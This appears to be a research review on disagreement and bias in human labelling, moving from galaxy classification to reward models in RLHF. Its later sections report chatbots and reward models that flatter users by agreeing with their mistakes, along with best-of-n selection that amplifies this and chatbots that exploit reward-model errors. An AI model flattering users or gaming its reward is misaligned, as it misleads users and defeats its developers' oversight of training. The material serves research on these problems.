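After reviewing 346 papers on data labelling published between 2020 and 2025, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Consensus Trap* that people often disagree because they have different experiences and values. They object to the usual methods, which treat disagreement as a sign that somebody is wrong, and argue that a majority vote erases those differences. Statistical models such as Dawid–Skene can make this worse by classing a consistent minority as unreliable.

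Their evidence includes a finding that people are more likely to flag hate speech when it targets their own racial group. They also argue that agreement can be artificial, because workers who fear losing pay may give the answer they think the company wants. A company could therefore get high agreement by punishing honest dissent.

This is a good argument against assuming that every minority answer is noise, but it doesn't show how often the minority is right. A thematic review can describe how researchers treat disagreement, but it can't measure how much of that disagreement comes from carelessness. Someone who mistakes a jackal for an aardwolf is wrong, whatever their background. Some of the review's examples are also about knowledge as much as values. For instance, it cites work in which men's perceptions of street safety missed the risks to women. If the question is how dangerous a street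 is for women, women may know more about it, and they are the experts whose labels should correct the majority's.

Questions of taste also contain noise, which repeated judgements can measure. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged pairs of AI answers again after three days. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons, with 74% for strong preferences and 59% for slight ones. Suppose each person has a stable preference and picks that answer with probability $q$ on any given day. Ignoring ties, the chance of making the same choice twice is

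$$q^2+(1-q)^2=0.68,$$

which gives $q=0.8$. Two people with exactly the same tastes would therefore also disagree in about a third of comparisons, with no difference in values and no lack of expertise. Real differences in taste show up only as disagreement beyond that level. Some choices may not reflect any stable preference at all, a possibility that Ghafouri and colleagues think researchers overlook when they treat all disagreement as a difference in values.

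Experts can also disagree about values. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) studied experts who judged the safety of AI answers about mental health, and concluded that they disagreed because they followed different professional frameworks and norms. Averaging their scores would produce a compromise that perhaps none of them would defend. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) makes a related point about reward models. Several answers to a request can be acceptable, but pooling everyone's choices into one score hides this.

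One judgement often mixes fact and value, so it helps to ask about them separately. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) did this with German comments on TikTok. Crowd workers agreed more about what a comment referred to (0.57–0.59 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) than about whether it was positive or negative (0.43–0.49). Similarly, a rater could say whether a medical answer gives the right dose and, separately, whether its tone is suitable. Pharmacists could then check the dose in a random subset of answers to correct the crowd's average.

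Pharmacists have no special authority on tone, and using them as the reference could introduce a bias. Suppose 60% of users prefer a short answer and 40% a detailed one, and the raters' choices match this. If 80% of pharmacists prefer the short answer, the correction would raise the estimate from 60% to 80%, which reflects the pharmacists' taste instead of the users'. The right reference for this question is a random sample of the people who will use the product. A company may also want to keep both answers available instead of training its model to give only the more popular one.

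## Models trained on biased labels

Many crowd labels are used to train models. Zoobot learns from volunteers' votes and reward models learn from raters' choices, and both are then applied to far more items than people could judge. A model that reproduces its training labels accurately also reproduces their shared errors, unless its designers prevent this. Astronomers have tried two ways to prevent it, and both have parallels in reward models. But reward models have a further problem, because developers use their scores to change the answers being scored.

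### Galaxy networks that copy the bias

Medina-Rosales, Cabrera-Vives and Miller (2023), in *Mitigating Bias in Deep Learning*, tested whether a network learns the bias in volunteers' labels. They took 121,984 galaxies from Galaxy Zoo 2 and gave each the label most volunteers had chosen, "smooth" or "disk". They trained a standard image network on most of these galaxies, then measured the bias in its labels using the method of Cabrera-Vives, Miller and Schneider, which compares similar galaxies in sharper and blurrier images.

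| Source of the labels | Bias score |
|---|---|
| Volunteers' votes | 0.370 |
| Standard network trained on those votes | 0.378 |
| Votes after the correction by Hart's team | 0.311 |
| Standard network trained on the corrected votes | 0.326 |
| Network trained on the raw votes, with a model of the bias | 0.287 |

Each score is uncertain by about 0.01, so the standard network was as biased as the votes it was trained on. Its labels matched the volunteers' for 92% of galaxies, which would normally count as a success.

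The network in the last row learned from the same biased votes but was much less biased than the votes themselves. Its advantage over the correction by Hart's team is smaller and could be partly due to chance. Since even perfect labels would score above zero, the table doesn't show what share of the bias is gone.

### A loss that allows for mislabelling

A standard network learns by minimising a loss, which is large when it gives a low probability to the label in the training data. Medina-Rosales and colleagues changed what the network has to predict. They assumed that each galaxy has a hidden true label, and that volunteers sometimes call a disk smooth. Let $q$ be the probability the network gives to a disk, and $m$ the chance that volunteers mislabel a disk. The probabilities of the two possible labels are then

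$$P(\text{labelled smooth})=(1-q)+q\,m,\qquad P(\text{labelled disk})=q\,(1-m).$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of whichever probability matches the volunteers' label. The chance of mislabelling depends on the resolution $\alpha$, which is the galaxy's apparent radius divided by the width of the blur:

$$m=e^{-\alpha^2/(2\theta^2)}.$$

With the team's estimate of 11.25 for $\theta$, volunteers would call a disk smooth 67% of the time at a resolution of 10, 21% at 20 and 3% at 30.

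Suppose volunteers labelled a galaxy smooth, but the network gives a probability of 0.9 that it has a disk. The ordinary loss is 2.3 at any resolution. The new loss is 2.1 at a resolution of 30 but only 0.35 at a resolution of 10. The new loss therefore penalizes predictions that contradict the volunteers almost as much as the ordinary loss does when the image is sharp, but much less when it is blurred.

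The loss also keeps the network from labelling every blurred galaxy a disk. Suppose the network cannot distinguish between 100 galaxies at a resolution of 10, and volunteers labelled 20 of them disks. The loss is smallest when $q(1-m)=0.20$, so $q=0.20/0.33$, or about 61%. The same calculation turns the number of planets volunteers found into an estimate of how many exist. The trained network needs only the image as input.

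The method rests on several assumptions:

- Volunteers never mistake a smooth galaxy for a disk.
- The chance of mislabelling a disk depends only on resolution, so bold spiral arms are as easy to miss as faint ones.
- This chance follows the curve above, reaching 100% for the blurriest images and falling towards zero for the sharpest.
- The true share of disks is the same at every resolution.

The team used the last assumption to estimate $\theta$. They sorted the galaxies into 1,525 groups by resolution and chose the value of $\theta$ that best explained why the share labelled smooth was larger in the blurrier groups. This step is the weakest because, unlike the bias measure, it does not compare galaxies of similar luminosity and physical size. If galaxies that look large really are more often disks, the team attributed part of that difference to blur, and the network finds too many disks.

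The bias measure depends on a similar assumption, so a better score is not fully independent evidence. Hubble images provide a better check, and the team found them for 11 galaxies that volunteers had called smooth and the new network called disks. Eight showed signs of spiral arms, and the other three looked lenticular but were unclear. This is encouraging, but the sample is very small and can't show how many disks the network still missed.

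Disk and elliptical galaxies typically fade differently from the centre outwards, which gives another check on the labels. About 40% of the galaxies that volunteers had called smooth faded like disks. Among the galaxies that Hart's team's correction had changed from smooth to disk, a surprising number faded like ellipticals. Medina-Rosales and colleagues think many of those changes were wrong.

### Inputs that don't depend on blur

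A classifier can also avoid some of the bias in its labels if its inputs don't include what caused the bias. Cabrera-Vives and colleagues examined a program that other astronomers had trained on three experts' labels. The program used each galaxy's colour, shape and concentration (how much of its light comes from the centre) instead of images. Its labels were less biased than the experts', although the experts had labelled too few galaxies to rule out chance. In larger samples, the program was clearly less biased than the volunteers and also less biased than another astronomer who had classified galaxies by eye.

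This could happen because of the choice of inputs. Spiral galaxies tend to be blue and ellipticals red, and blurring hides a galaxy's arms but not its colour. The program can learn from clear images that blue galaxies are usually spirals, then correctly label a blurred blue galaxy as a spiral when an expert would call it elliptical. If its inputs had shown how blurred each image was, it could have learned that blurred galaxies are usually labelled elliptical. Cabrera-Vives and colleagues point out that inputs good enough to reproduce every training label would also reproduce all of the bias. Hayes and colleagues used the same principle when they withheld spin direction from the program that selected their spirals.

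A program that relies on colour will misclassify many unusual galaxies, such as red spirals and blue ellipticals, even in images sharp enough for anyone to see a spiral's arms. Astronomers are often especially interested in these galaxies. They also couldn't safely use the program's labels to study how colour relates to shape, because the labels depend partly on colour. Cabrera-Vives and colleagues suggest using people and programs together, since a disagreement between them may point to an unusual galaxy.

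### What reward models learn from preferences

A reward model processes the whole answer, including its length, layout and tone, so it can learn any habit in the raters' choices. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested this by having four reward models score the edited answer pairs they had shown to people. Each pair differed mainly in one of five features: length, list-like structure, jargon, agreement with the user, or vagueness. All four models were trained on the same public preference dataset.

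For each pair, they compared the difference in a feature between the two answers with which answer was chosen. The correlation averaged +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people, so more of a feature tended to raise an answer's chances with the reward models and slightly lower them with people. The results varied by feature. People and reward models both favored structured answers, but for jargon and vagueness the reward models' choices differed from the human majority's on more than half of the pairs.

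The jargon result suggests that a reward model can be biased even if the raters are not. People disliked jargon in the edited pairs but slightly favoured answers containing it in ordinary data, perhaps because those answers showed more expertise. A reward model trained on ordinary answers may therefore reward the jargon instead of the expertise, and more careful raters would not necessarily prevent this.

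Bharadwaj's team also tested three AI models that developers use as judges. The models chose the answer that agreed with the user about 75–85% of the time, while people did so about half the time. Replacing human raters with AI judges may therefore make flattery worse.

To correct the reward models, the team took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature and used an AI model to add that feature to the losing answer. The edited answer was still labeled as the loser, so training on these pairs taught the reward models not to favor the feature. Disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5% of pairs, and scores on a general test of reward models changed little. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length.

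Disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure, and from 40.6% to 44.4% for agreement with the user. The reward models had chosen structured answers about as often as people did, and answers that agreed with the user less often, so there was no excess preference to remove. The method always puts the feature in the losing answer, whether or not people like it. A developer should measure what people prefer before applying such a correction.

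Training on ties is a gentler alternative. When two equally good answers differ in length, training penalizes the reward model for scoring one higher, which reduces the weight it gives to length. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) chooses, from a fixed pool of ties, those expected to most reduce reliance on features like length. But someone has to establish that the answers are equally good without relying on raters who share the bias.

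### Removing a feature from a reward model

A developer can't easily hide an answer's length from a model that reads it, but can remove part of the model's internal record of it. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, did this with five reward models. Just before producing a score, such a model represents the answer as a long list of numbers, $h$. The team calculated the average difference between the lists for long and short correct answers to the same mathematics questions. Scaled to length one, this gives a direction $p$, and they removed the part of $h$ that lies along it:

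$$h_{\text{new}}=h-(p\cdot h)\,p.$$

The test for length bias paired a wrong answer of about 180 words with a correct answer to the same question, which had either 170 or 480 words. An unbiased model should choose the correct answer equally often at both lengths. The oldest of the five models chose it more often when it was long. Several newer models chose it more often when it was short, apparently because their developers had trained them on data selected to remove a preference for length. Removing the length direction reduced both biases.

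The team found a similar problem with expressions of doubt. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to the correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average, and the same method reduced this effect. Average accuracy on a general test of reward models fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%, with length removed and did not change with expressions of doubt removed.

The method did not work for flattery. Even on questions the reward models could answer correctly, they chose a wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time if the user had suggested it. Removing the direction for agreement made them less likely to agree with mistaken users, but also less likely to agree with users who were right, or caused other problems. Classifying galaxies by colour raises a similar problem, because removing a feature that partly indicates the right answer also loses some correct judgements.

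### How selection enlarges a small bias

If volunteers mistake spiral galaxies for ellipticals, the catalogue is wrong but the galaxies are unchanged. Training a chatbot on a reward, however, shifts its answers towards whatever raters or the reward model overvalue, so the bias also changes what people read.

Suppose a chatbot pads half of its answers with unnecessary text. True quality is spread evenly from 0 to 10 among both padded and plain answers. A reward model measures quality perfectly, except that it adds one point for padding. When it compares a padded answer with a plain one, the padded answer wins about 60% of the time, which is a modest bias.

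Now the developer generates $n$ drafts for each request and keeps the one with the highest score. Only padded drafts can score above 10. A tenth of them do, which is 5% of all drafts. The chance that at least one of the $n$ drafts scores above 10 is $1-0.95^n$, and in that case a padded draft wins. Otherwise the two kinds are about equally likely to win. For two or more drafts, the share of padded winners is therefore very close to

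$$1-\tfrac12\times0.95^{\,n}.$$

| Drafts per request | Padded answers | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5.0 |
| 4 | 59% | 8.0 |
| 16 | 78% | 9.3 |
| 64 | 98% | 9.7 |

The reward model's bias stays at one point, but it affects the choice more when there are more drafts, because the best drafts are all close to 10 in quality and the extra point decides between them. Average quality also rises, so a developer who tracked only quality would see steady improvement while padded drafts became the usual choice.

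Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived a general formula for this effect. Let $g$ be 1 if a draft has the feature and 0 if it does not, and let $U$ be the share of the chatbot's drafts that score no higher than this one. Choosing the best of $n$ drafts changes the share of answers with the feature by

$$n\,\operatorname{Cov}\!\left(g,\,U^{\,n-1}\right).$$

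The covariance is positive if drafts with the feature are more common among those with the highest scores.

They tested the idea on questions in which the user expresses a false belief. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score for about 30–40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring answer from a larger set of drafts made the chatbot agree with mistaken users more often on these questions and less often on the others.

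Training can also enlarge a bias, as it did with the women's names in Ferrara and colleagues' work on signed answers. However, how strongly raters prefer a feature doesn't fully determine how much training increases it. In the same team's data from real raters, people favoured long answers and formatted answers about equally, but ordinary training lengthened the answers without clearly increasing the formatting.

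OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how a small bias grew in ChatGPT. While training the optional "Nerdy" personality, OpenAI used a reward meant to encourage a playful style. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, that reward gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins.

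The habit also spread to answers without that personality. OpenAI thinks this was partly because it trained each model on answers from earlier models, which already mentioned goblins too often. The report doesn't attribute the error to human raters, but a preference learned from raters could spread in the same way.

### Why corrections go out of date

The right correction can depend on how strongly a developer selects or trains for high scores. Suppose a user makes a mistake. Half of the chatbot's drafts correct it, and each scores 2. The other half agree with the user. Of these, nine in ten score 0, and one in ten is especially charming and scores 5. The agreeing drafts average only 0.5, so the reward model appears to score correcting the user higher.

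If the developer chooses the best of four drafts, the share of chosen drafts that agree with the user falls from 50% to 23%. With 64 drafts it rises to 96%, because the set almost always contains a charming draft. A test with four drafts would suggest that no correction was needed.

Shapira and colleagues calculated the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop it from increasing during reinforcement learning. With $\beta$ for how strongly training favours high scores, the penalty is

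$$\lambda=\max\left(0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{A}{C}\right).$$

$A$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over the agreeing drafts, and $C$ is the same average over the correcting ones, where $r$ is a draft's score. In the example, no penalty is needed when $\beta$ is 0.5, but the penalty should be 0.76 points when $\beta$ is 1 and 1.85 when $\beta$ is 2. Shapira's team did not test the penalty in training. Using it would require a reliable way to detect agreement, which is difficult when a user only implies a belief.

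Correcting one bias can also make another worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small chatbot with a penalty for long answers. The strongest penalty shortened its average answer from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the chatbot also expressed more confidence, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty caused neither the rise in confidence nor the drop in accuracy, so the penalty was responsible.

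The team suggests that a length penalty discourages expressions of doubt, which add words and which reward models already tend to score low. Shorter answers might also leave less room to work out a fact before stating it. The chatbot's accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only that and answer length would have missed the problem.

Lamparth and colleagues also proved that no score calculated on a fixed set of answers can guarantee that such a correction will work, even if the true quality of every answer is known. Their proof uses four starting chatbots with the same reward model, correction and test answers. All test scores are identical, but the correction succeeds cleanly for only one chatbot. This can happen because the new answers a chatbot gives after training depend on what it was like before training, and the test set may not include any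 similar answers.

Of 30 published studies of such corrections, none reported enough evidence to show that the correction had removed one bias without enlarging another. The team recommends that developers use the corrected reward model to train at least two different chatbots or select from their answers, then check the new answers for length, confidence and flattery as well as correctness.

One published length correction reduced the average strength of the correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037 with all prompts pooled. But when Lamparth's team compared answers to the same prompt, the four newer reward models favoured shorter ones, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than before the correction. A developer who used the correction to choose among drafts for one prompt would have replaced one length bias with another.

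Reward models also become less accurate as a chatbot's answers become less like those that raters saw. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) address this in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* by periodically retraining the reward model on the old preference pairs with new weights. If the current chatbot is three times as likely as the original to write one answer in a pair and twice as likely to write the other, the pair counts six times as much. This improved results in summarising and chatbot tasks without new labels. But it changes only how much each old choice counts, so any bias in those choices remains.

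Collecting new labels is more expensive but covers answers that the old data lacked. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulated four rounds of gathering preferences on the chatbot's latest answers, retraining the reward model and training the chatbot again. The chatbot exploited errors in the reward model less with each round, though it never stopped entirely. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds.

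In that simulation, a larger reward model stood in for the raters, and the team treated its preferences as correct by definition. Human raters who overvalue length would presumably do so in every round. New preferences from these raters can help a reward model predict them more accurately, but finding the raters' shared errors would require new known-answer items or expert checks on the latest answers.
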